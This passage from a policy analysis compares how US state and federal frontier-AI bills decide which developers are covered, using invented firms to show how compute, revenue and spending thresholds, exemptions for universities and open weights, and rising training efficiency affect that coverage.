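The cutoff has to be fairly low, or the screen will miss capable models trained with less compute, as a plain compute rule does. Halden's hacking model, trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, would escape testing even with a cutoff of 10^25. Lowering the cutoff to 10^24 would catch it but make testing much more burdensome. If the tests cost $500,000, they would add about 7% to the cost of a training run at 10^25 operations and about 70% at 10^24.

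H.R. 8094 uses a billion parameters as a very loose first screen, then covers models that either meet its capability trigger or exceed 10^26 operations. A model above 10^26 operations would be covered even if it did badly on every dangerous task. Ball's draft is closer to a two-stage design. It selects developers by their spending, then requires each developer's framework to set its own capability thresholds and state what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A model reaching a threshold for the first time would count as a critical safety incident.

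Legislators could require a framework at the first stage, because publishing one costs relatively little, and reserve audits or government access for models that show dangerous abilities. Anthropic, too, has suggested adding a capability threshold later.

### Designation by an agency

An agency could also designate models case by case, as the European Commission can for models below the EU's compute cutoff. Designation could cover Halden's hacking model without making every other small developer run tests. Halden would also know whether it was covered, because the duty would start when the agency notified it.

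The agency would first have to find the model, which is hard when small developers don't have to report anything. A voluntary system makes finding models harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the executive order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the criteria too narrowly.

The other difficulty is how much discretion officials have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers.

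Outside assessors would catch technical errors but wouldn't stop a government from favouring one company, which the Center for American Progress considers a serious danger. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal in court would help prevent favouritism. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes further by requiring Congress to approve any new definition that the Secretary of Energy proposes. That requirement would prevent most abuse but would be far too slow for designating individual models.

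OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as the main federal body for frontier AI safety. The choice of agency matters because a civilian agency such as CAISI could publish its criteria more easily than the NSA. It would also be easier to trust with designating developers if they only had to publish a framework as a result, because a mistake would then create some paperwork for a company but would not delay its product.

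## Exemptions for universities and open-weight releases

A developer can fall outside a framework law because it is too small to meet the threshold, as many start-ups are under a revenue test, or because the statute expressly exempts it. A small developer becomes covered once it grows past the threshold, but an exempt developer stays outside the law however capable its models become.

Some legislators have written explicit exemptions for universities and for open models, which anyone can download and run. Illinois SB 315 and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act contain neither exemption.

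| Text | Universities | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No exemption | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | Exempt for academic research, if in New York | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | No exemption | No exemption; publishing weights can require a new report |
| H.R. 8094 | No exemption; nonprofits expressly covered | "Fully open-source" models exempt; 10 million monthly downloads is a trigger |

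### Universities

KPMG's comparison shows that, of the three states with framework laws, only New York explicitly excludes universities. The New York State Senate text excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also excludes Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that shares a computing centre, and does not limit that exclusion to research.

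Illinois modelled its Act partly on New York's but left out the university exclusion, so a university there is exempt only if it falls below the revenue or computing threshold. Suppose Corran, an invented private university in Illinois, takes in $2 billion a year from tuition, its hospital and research grants. The revenue test counts all gross revenue, so Corran is well above the $500 million threshold. Only the 10^26 computing cutoff keeps it outside the law, because few universities can spend $70 million on one training run. If computing became much cheaper, Corran could have to publish a framework while a start-up with the same model but less revenue did not.

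A state university may be outside the Illinois law for a different reason. The Illinois General Assembly defines a developer as a "person" and ends its list of persons with "any other nongovernmental organization". A state university is a government body, so it could argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. Corran couldn't make that argument, even if it trained an identical model. New York's definition of a person ends with the same phrase.

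Illinois also gives researchers some relief regardless of who they are. A frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a model, but giving the model to someone mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it does not count as deploying. Corran could send its weights to another laboratory for study without publishing a report. New York's definition of deploying leaves out "researching".

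The federal bills do not exempt universities. Under the FRONTIER Act, universities are unlikely to have to publish a framework because of the $1 billion spending test, though one that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to report on the model when releasing it. H.R. 8094, by contrast, expressly extends the FTC's authority, which normally covers for-profit businesses, to nonprofit organisations. If Corran offered the public a model with strong abilities at risky tasks, it would have to make the bill's disclosures, whatever the model's training compute.

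The case for New York's exclusion of universities is that academics already publish much of their work, and that a compliance team would use up money meant for research. But the danger of a model doesn't depend on who trained it, and a university's servers might be easier to break into than a large company's. The exclusion is also broader than this argument requires, because it removes every duty in the law, including the duty to report a critical safety incident. If someone stole a New York university's weights and used them to hurt people, the university would not have to tell the state. Excluding universities from only the framework duty would save most of the cost and still require them to report incidents.

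The exclusion is also limited to colleges "in New York State", while the law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. If New Yorkers used Corran's model, the exclusion would not protect Corran.

### When a company pays for the training

A company could pay for a training run that a university can't afford. Suppose Halden, with $700 million in revenue, gives a New York university $90 million and asks for nothing in return. The university trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its findings. The law excludes the university, and Halden has only made a donation, so neither has to publish a safety framework. Halden would have had to publish one if it had trained the model itself.

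The result changes if Halden takes part. New York's duties apply to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If Halden supplied the chips, sent its engineers and took home the weights, the state could reasonably treat it as a developer. The exclusion would still protect the university, but its wording does not cover a business partner.

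Between these cases, the exemption depends on the meaning of "to the extent". One training run might produce both academic papers and a model that Halden sells. The papers are academic research and the product probably isn't, but the run can't be divided between them, and the law has no test for which purpose counts. Who funded the run and who owns the computers don't settle the matter either, because the definition refers only to training.

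Halden's grant would not usually make it an affiliate of the university, because funding research does not usually give the funder control of the institution. But if Corran held most of the shares in a 20-person company founded by the university's professors, the company would be Corran's affiliate, and Illinois would add Corran's $2 billion to the company's own revenue. The company would then have to publish a framework if it trained a model above 10^26 operations, while an independent start-up of the same size would owe only short reports.

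### How the texts treat published weights

H.R. 8094 has the clearest exemption for open models. The U.S. House of Representatives text exempts any "fully open-source model" from the FTC's rules but, as Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* points out, doesn't fully define the term. Used strictly, it means that the developer has published the training code and data as well as the weights, under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose. Many popular open-weight models would fail that standard because their developers keep the training data private.

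The bill's download trigger suggests that its drafters intended a strict meaning. A model can reach 10 million downloads a month only if its weights are available, so if publishing the weights were enough for the exemption, the trigger would cover almost nothing. If Halden published a model's weights but not its data, and people downloaded the model 12 million times a month, Halden would have to make the disclosures. If it published the data and code too, it probably wouldn't.

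The exemption makes some sense in a law about transparency, since a fully open developer has already revealed much of what the bill requires. But the developer may not have revealed how the model performs on questions about weapons, which the bill also requires. The exemption also applies whichever trigger the model meets. The capability trigger would cover Halden's small model that can break into hospital networks, but the model would become exempt if Halden put all of its ingredients online.

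The Illinois and New York laws have no open-weight exemption. Both define deploying as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This includes publishing its weights, so a developer must publish its short report by the time it releases them. But a revenue test can exempt some open-weight developers in practice, because a laboratory that gives its models away may never earn $500 million. It doesn't exempt a large technology company that publishes weights but earns its money from other business.

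Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that releases a model's weights may have to publish a new report. The act's July text (U.S. House of Representatives) defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and it gives releasing the weights as an example. If Halden sold access to a model through its website in March and published the weights in July, it would need a second public report in July. For the largest developers, the Commerce Department could also order an extra independent assessment. A developer might argue that releasing a weak model doesn't make a new assessment necessary.

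By contrast, the White House's voluntary review exempts open-weight models from US companies, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

Newer bills would give the government a stronger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were before Congress in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, unlike the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which matters most for open weights because a regulator can't undo their publication.

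### The case for exempting open weights

Supporters of open release often cite competition with China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories "the global default for open-weight AI" and proposes a safe harbor, meaning legal protection, for American open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. On this view, if a duty discourages an American company from publishing weights, just as many open models will be in use, but more of them will come from developers who publish no framework that a US regulator could enforce.

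Cost is another argument. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that BSA, the software trade group, believes businesses across many industries benefit from open-weight models, partly because they make AI cheaper. A company that can run a model on its own machines also depends less on a single supplier's prices.

Researchers have their own reasons to support exemptions for open-weight releases. With the weights, they can examine a model's internal computations, test it without the developer's permission and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Outsiders may therefore find problems that the developer missed or did not want to disclose. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can change or withdraw it at any time. A developer that gives its model away may also have no sales revenue to pay for lawyers and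 auditors.

These are good reasons not to ban open release, but they are weaker reasons to exempt it from a duty to publish a safety framework. Outsiders who inspect the weights can learn what a model does, but not how its developer decided that release was safe or how it protected the weights beforehand. They also start inspecting only after release, when the decision can no longer be changed. The lack of sales is a better argument, but a revenue or spending test already addresses it without exempting the industry's largest companies.

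The competition argument is harder to answer because it depends on how companies would behave. If American developers stopped publishing weights rather than explain their decisions, the law would have made things worse. Nobody has shown that a publication duty would have this effect. Mandatory audits or government approval seem more likely to cause it, because they cost more and can delay a release.

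### Why publication raises the stakes

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the problem that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. If Halden learns that people are using its closed model to plan attacks, it can close their accounts, repair the model or switch it off. If it has published the weights, it can only take down its own copy, and everyone who downloaded the model still has it and can pass it on.

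Releasing a model's weights also removes many safeguards. A closed developer typically runs filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and it watches for suspicious accounts. These safeguards run on the developer's computers and aren't part of the weights. The released model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning the model on examples of it complying. This usually takes far less computing than training the model from scratch.

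All the framework laws require developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, and an open-weight developer may have to admit that it can do very little after release. The public would want to know this beforehand. The developer's safety case therefore also has to rest on the model being harmless even without safeguards, so its tests should include versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

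### Why the gap with closed models matters

An exemption for open-weight models would matter less if they were many years behind closed ones, because governments and companies would have time to prepare for each new ability before anyone could download a model that has it. If the gap were six months, they would have much less time.

If a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks in January, an open model without its filters might match it by July. Both supporters and opponents of an exemption can cite this lag. Supporters can argue that open models mostly repeat abilities that closed ones have already shown, which gives everyone some warning. That argument is reasonable for software, because hospitals can use the time to repair their systems, but much weaker for biological weapons, because six months is too short to prepare for a new disease. Six months is also short compared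 with the pace of legislation. Illinois's framework duty, for example, begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the Act.

### Developers outside the United States

Many developers build on Chinese open models, and on paper the state laws reach the laboratories that make them. The laws apply to a model that anyone deploys or operates even partly in the state, and neither Illinois nor New York limits developers to American companies or counts only American revenue. If a New York business downloads and runs a Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the model is operating in New York. A large Chinese technology group could therefore have to publish a framework, but a start-up laboratory might fall below the revenue test, so the laws might miss some of the laboratories that matter most.

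The FRONTIER Act is less certain to cover a foreign developer's spending. It counts amounts paid "in interstate or foreign commerce", and in US law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. A laboratory in Beijing that paid local engineers and rented local data centres could argue that little of its spending qualified. It might then have to report on its models but not publish a framework.

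A court would also need authority over the developer. US courts can generally bind a foreign company only if it has directed some activity at the state or country concerned. A developer that sells access to American customers has clearly done so, but one that only uploads free model weights to a public site has a much better defence. Even if the state won, it would have trouble collecting the penalty from a company with no property in the United States, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to help.

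Enforcement would therefore fall mostly on Americans who handle the model, and a loosely worded provision in both state laws could allow this. Illinois can fine "any person" $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" in the state when no current disclosure statement is on file, according to the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an earlier version of the Act. New York's provision has almost the same wording. A local business running a Chinese model could argue, probably correctly, that only large frontier developers have to file the statement.

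H.R. 8094 would apply to American companies more directly, because it covers anyone who "provides use of" a foundation model. If a US cloud company offered customers a Chinese open-weight model with strong abilities at risky tasks, the cloud company would have to make the disclosures, including a summary of training data it had never seen. Unless the model was fully open-source, the company might have to stop offering it.

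The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts "in concert" with it. An American site that kept distributing the weights after receiving notice might be bound, and could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The order would cover modified versions of the model, but it would not bind strangers who had already downloaded it and were working alone.

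Khawam argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is one plausible chokepoint, because a foreign developer needs them to build a model. But chip controls, like fines on American hosts, would only limit who can build or use a model. Neither would make a foreign laboratory publish a safety framework.

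## Which companies each test would cover today

Applying a coverage threshold to a company requires knowing its revenue, the computing used to train its largest model and, for some tests, its spending on AI development. Listed companies publish their revenue, but few developers publish the other two figures. Most public figures for training compute are outside estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

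### Counting models above the cutoffs

In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch's data to count the models above each cutoff. Three models exceeded 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that California's rule would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

CSIS's count of three is a minimum, because a model without a published estimate may still be above the cutoff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders need those details to calculate compute. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable new models of 2023 had a known compute figure. Epoch also can't count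 a model its developer has never announced, whereas the laws count any frontier model a developer has trained.

It is also unclear which three models belong in the count. A list Epoch AI published in mid-2025 put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the cutoff, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, above it. Epoch called the Claude estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Anyone applying California's rule to that list would have named xAI and Anthropic instead of xAI and OpenAI.

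By CSIS's count, at least three models now exceed 10^26 operations, though only the two Grok models clearly do. The true number is almost certainly higher. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would pass this threshold by the start of 2027. In September 2026, it still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run.

More models are known to exceed 10^25. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33, and Grok 4 brings the total to at least 34. Epoch had no numerical estimate for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but listed them because of their performance and their developers' access to chips. CSIS counts only about eighteen, probably in part because it leaves out models without a numerical estimate. Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models also exceed 10^25.

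GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so it isn't safe to fill the gaps by assuming that each new flagship model is bigger than the last. The companies' hardware is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for Halden's run, a tenth of those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about eight and a half days. OpenAI could easily have crossed the cutoff several times, but its capacity doesn't prove that it did.

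### Twelve developers under four rules

The table applies the rule shared by California, New York and Illinois, Michigan's compute-cost test, the July text of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June proposal. "Yes" means the evidence leaves little doubt that the company is covered. "Probably" means the evidence points towards coverage but doesn't settle it, and "unknown" means the evidence for at least one deciding figure is missing or too weak.

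| Developer | Largest run that Epoch AI estimates above 10^25 | State rule: 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Michigan H.B. 4668 | FRONTIER Act's framework tier | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
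| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| xAI | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | None | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | None | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
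| Safe Superintelligence | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Except for Grok 4's, the compute estimates date from mid-2025, so several of these developers have probably trained larger models since. The figure for Llama 4 Behemoth was preliminary because Meta was still training the model.

The five companies at the top of the table clearly meet the revenue tests. Anthropic's annualised revenue (current monthly sales multiplied by twelve) reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI together at about $100 billion in July. Google and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year. Whether the state rule and the FRONTIER Act cover each of the five therefore depends almost entirely on whether one of its models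 exceeded 10^26 operations.

Google probably has a model above the cutoff. Its Gemini 1.0 Ultra was already at half the cutoff, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The case for Meta is weaker because its largest model on Epoch's list, also at about half the cutoff, was much newer than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Meta is the clearest example of a company whose coverage depends on the rule's design, since Michigan's bill and Anthropic's proposal would cover it and the other two might not.

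Michigan's $100 million threshold is very low for a company as large as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If just over 1% of that went into training foundation models, Anthropic reached the threshold in that quarter alone.

Grok 4 is a 2025 model, so its training falls outside the 12-month window and no longer counts for xAI. But xAI would almost certainly qualify on newer work. Its Colossus 2 data centre has computing power equal to 1.5 million H100 chips, and using 0.5% of that capacity for a year would cost about $118 million at $1.80 per chip-hour.

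### Laboratories with money and little revenue

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Both companies started with investors' money, so they are real examples of the version of Halden that is rich but sells little. Neither is on Epoch's list.

If neither company has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, the state rule, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal all exempt both, however much they spend. Only Michigan's bill, which has no compute cutoff, could cover them.

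Anthropic is an example of how the four rules treat a laboratory in its early years. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and Epoch reports that this spending has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have spent about $1.7 billion in 2024. Michigan's test would very probably have covered Anthropic that year, and so would the rule that Anthropic later proposed, if enough of the spending went on research. The state rule and the FRONTIER Act would both have exempted it. Its largest model on Epoch's list that year was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and the first model that Epoch estimated above 10^26, Grok 3, came out in February 2025.

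Epoch AI, citing The Information, put Anthropic's projected 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its projected loss at $5.2 billion before depreciation and similar items, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Both the revenue test and the spending test would have covered a company of that size. The choice between the two tests therefore matters mainly for a few years in a successful laboratory's life, or for longer if the laboratory chooses to do research for many years without selling anything.

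### Companies that earn most of their money elsewhere

A company with $100 billion in annual sales passes $500 million by the end of January 2, so the revenue test doesn't exclude Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, even in a year when they do no serious work on frontier models. If Microsoft trained a single model above 10^26 operations, the state rule would count all its software and cloud sales and require a framework at once.

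The state rule could cover a large company but not a smaller rival with an identical model. Epoch lists Doubao-pro, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, at 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If ByteDance and Moonshot each trained a model with about four times as many operations, just over the cutoff, ByteDance's advertising income would bring it under the state rule, but Moonshot's coverage would depend on its AI sales.

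Spending on AI is a better measure of these companies' AI work, but the available figures are rough. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the largest cloud and internet companies to make nearly $700 billion of AI capital investments this year. Some of that money pays for future data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Microsoft and Amazon also rent much of their capacity to other companies, so their investment doesn't show how much they spend on their own models. But even a tiny share of that investment would reach $1 billion, so the unknown cells in their rows are there because compute figures are missing.

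Anthropic's proposal counts only AI-derived revenue, which may not include what a company earns by supplying other developers. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a reported contract, revealed in a SpaceX filing, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing from xAI, now part of SpaceX. At that rate, xAI would earn $500 million in 12 days. All of it is gross revenue under the state rule. Under Anthropic's proposal, xAI could argue that it is rent for chips and that the AI belongs to its customer. The argument wouldn't help xAI, which spends far more than $1 billion on AI, but it might help a data centre company that trained one modest model of its own.

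Revenue-sharing agreements can make it unclear whether a younger company meets the $500 million threshold. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google. Both developers are so far above the threshold that these payments don't affect whether they are covered. But suppose customers pay $600 million for Halden's model through a cloud company that keeps 20%, leaving Halden with $480 million. Whether Halden is covered depends on whether its accounts record the customers' full payments or only its share, and the phrase "gross revenues" in the state laws doesn't make clear which figure counts.

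### Chinese developers

Americans use Chinese models heavily. Fortune (2026) reported that the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many companies' models, were all Chinese at one point in mid-July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) names their developers as Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. These rankings cover only OpenRouter's users, mostly software developers, but Fortune found that mainstream companies were adopting the models too.

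Epoch's mid-2025 list shows no Chinese developer above 10^26 operations. The largest Chinese model with an estimate was Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-pro and models of about 10^25 from Z.ai and Huawei. On that evidence, the state rule and the FRONTIER Act would have covered no Chinese developer, while Anthropic's proposal could have covered these three developers, depending on their finances. The list predates Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, so it can't settle whether the tests would cover Moonshot today.

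Some of these companies probably earn too little revenue to be covered, even if their models are large enough. Epoch found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If those two were still earning about $100 billion a year, the six would earn about $10 billion in total, an average of $1.7 billion each. But firms that also sell cloud services and advertising may earn most of that, so Moonshot or DeepSeek could be above or below $500 million.

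Michigan's test is hard to apply to a Chinese company because it values computing at US cloud prices. According to Fortune, China's Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese-made hardware. If no American cloud company rents out those chips, they have no US cloud price. An official would then have to estimate what the same training would have cost on Nvidia chips, and the bill gives no method for doing so.

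### Who could check each test

A developer knows how much compute it used for training, and the companies that rent it chips know part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly use rented capacity. Anthropic has agreements with both Amazon and xAI, and either supplier could confirm how many chips it provided and for how long. But if Anthropic pre-trained a model in one company's data centres and did the reinforcement learning in the other's, neither supplier would see the total. Both suppliers also build competing models, so Anthropic would want a neutral auditor to collect the figures. Google, Meta and xAI can train in their own data centres, in which case no outside supplier could confirm their figures.

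Outsiders have to estimate how much compute a developer used to train a model. Epoch prefers to calculate this from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. When a developer publishes neither set of figures, Epoch estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this fallback method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the 10^25 cutoff.

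Estimating training compute from benchmark scores doesn't work for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and therefore score higher than other models trained with the same compute. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models. In its main database, Epoch AI treats a "speculative" estimate as accurate only within a factor of 30 in either direction. Such estimates are good enough for studying trends over many models, but a state could hardly use one to justify fining a company.

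Revenue is the easiest test to check, at least for publicly traded companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all publish audited accounts. Anthropic filed to go public in June, and Brookhart and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI took its figures for their spending on research computing directly from the documents they published for investors. For a private company, normally only tax authorities, auditors and investors see reliable figures.

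Spending on AI development is harder to check, because company accounts rarely separate it from other research. Epoch tried to break down AI companies' spending into categories, but had enough data only for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Even for Anthropic, it couldn't separate the cost of staff. An accountant would need a company's internal records to tell whether it had reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. Michigan's test requires the same records, plus agreement on a market price.

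### What disclosure would settle the unknown cells

The table has 28 unknown cells. Eight of them, in the rows for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, depend only on compute. Each company could fill in its own by stating whether it has trained any model with more than 10^25 operations and any with more than 10^26. The same statement from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would turn every "probably" in their rows into a yes or a no. It would take almost no work to prepare, since each company already has to know the answer to comply with California's law, and it would reveal much less to competitors than an exact figure.

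The other 20 cells are for Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. These developers should first state whether they have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, because if they have not, three of the four columns can be filled in without any financial information. Mistral has already passed that threshold, since Mistral Large 2 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Anthropic's proposal would therefore cover Mistral if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its research spending exceeded $1 billion. A signed statement from its auditor on whether it exceeded each figure would be enough to settle this. To fill in Michigan's column, all five developers would also need to disclose the market value of the computing they used on foundation models over the past 12 months.

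Illinois's public list of covered developers won't be enough to fill in these cells, because a company's absence from the list doesn't show which condition it fails to meet. Legislators could fix this by requiring every developer above 10^25 operations to file a one-page statement answering yes or no to each part of the test, with a penalty for false answers.

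## What happens when training becomes more efficient

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations is useful only while it separates the models legislators worry about from the rest. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model that once needed 10^26 operations can later be trained with fewer. Often at the same time, budgets grow and computing gets cheaper, so models far less capable than the leading ones exceed the threshold.

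*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, argues that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, regulation based on compute would probably stop working.

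### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The data end in 2023 and cover mainly pre-training.

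Newer estimates of yearly efficiency gains are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research group MIRI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. For each level of ability, it plotted the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the published estimates, which ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

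The estimates differ so much partly because few developers disclose their compute and models soon reach the top scores on any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to hold compute fixed and measure how much ability rose each year. The fastest gain was 16 times the slowest.

Part of the measured gain may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. Developers replaced an older design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then trained models on more data relative to their size. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, new methods help small developers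 less than large ones, and models trained below a cutoff gain dangerous abilities more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, 100 million times below the usual US cutoff.

Better training data is the other likely source of progress, and smaller developers can buy it or generate it with someone else's model. MIRI tried to measure how quickly a later developer can match today's leading model by any method, including copying, which is the rate that matters for a law about catastrophic risk. But all of these rates come from general benchmarks, and the cost of training a model that can help with a biological weapon may fall faster or more slowly.

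### From 10^26 to 10^25

If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years, since 3^2.1 ≈ 10. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 by then.

Training costs fall even faster because computing also gets cheaper. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Matching a $1 billion run would then cost $100 million after about 19 months. Epoch AI's latest figure for chips is 1.49 times a year, which would shorten that time by about a month.

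| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 10^26 ability needs 10^25 after | A $1 billion run costs $100 million after |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 27 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 19 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 8 months |

Leading developers also increase their training compute during those 25 months. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, a leader that started at 10^26 would reach about 2.9 × 10^27. A 10^26 cutoff would then be ten times the compute needed to reach the original ability, and the leaders' largest runs would use almost 30 times the cutoff.

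### The price of using a model

Reports of falling AI prices often describe what customers pay to run a finished model, not how much computation it takes to train one. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other milestones fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. A legislator who used the 40-fold figure in the calculation above would wrongly conclude that an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train would need only 10^25 in less than eight months.

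Falling prices don't by themselves show that training has become more efficient, because a price can fall when companies compete harder or chips improve, even if training takes as much compute as before. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes some of these effects by using only open-weight models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites that paper's result, about threefold a year, beside Epoch AI's eight-month halving time and a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The post presents them as three independent sources that agree. But the threefold figure describes the operations needed to answer a question, so it doesn't confirm the rate for training.

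### Forecasts of how many models will cross the line

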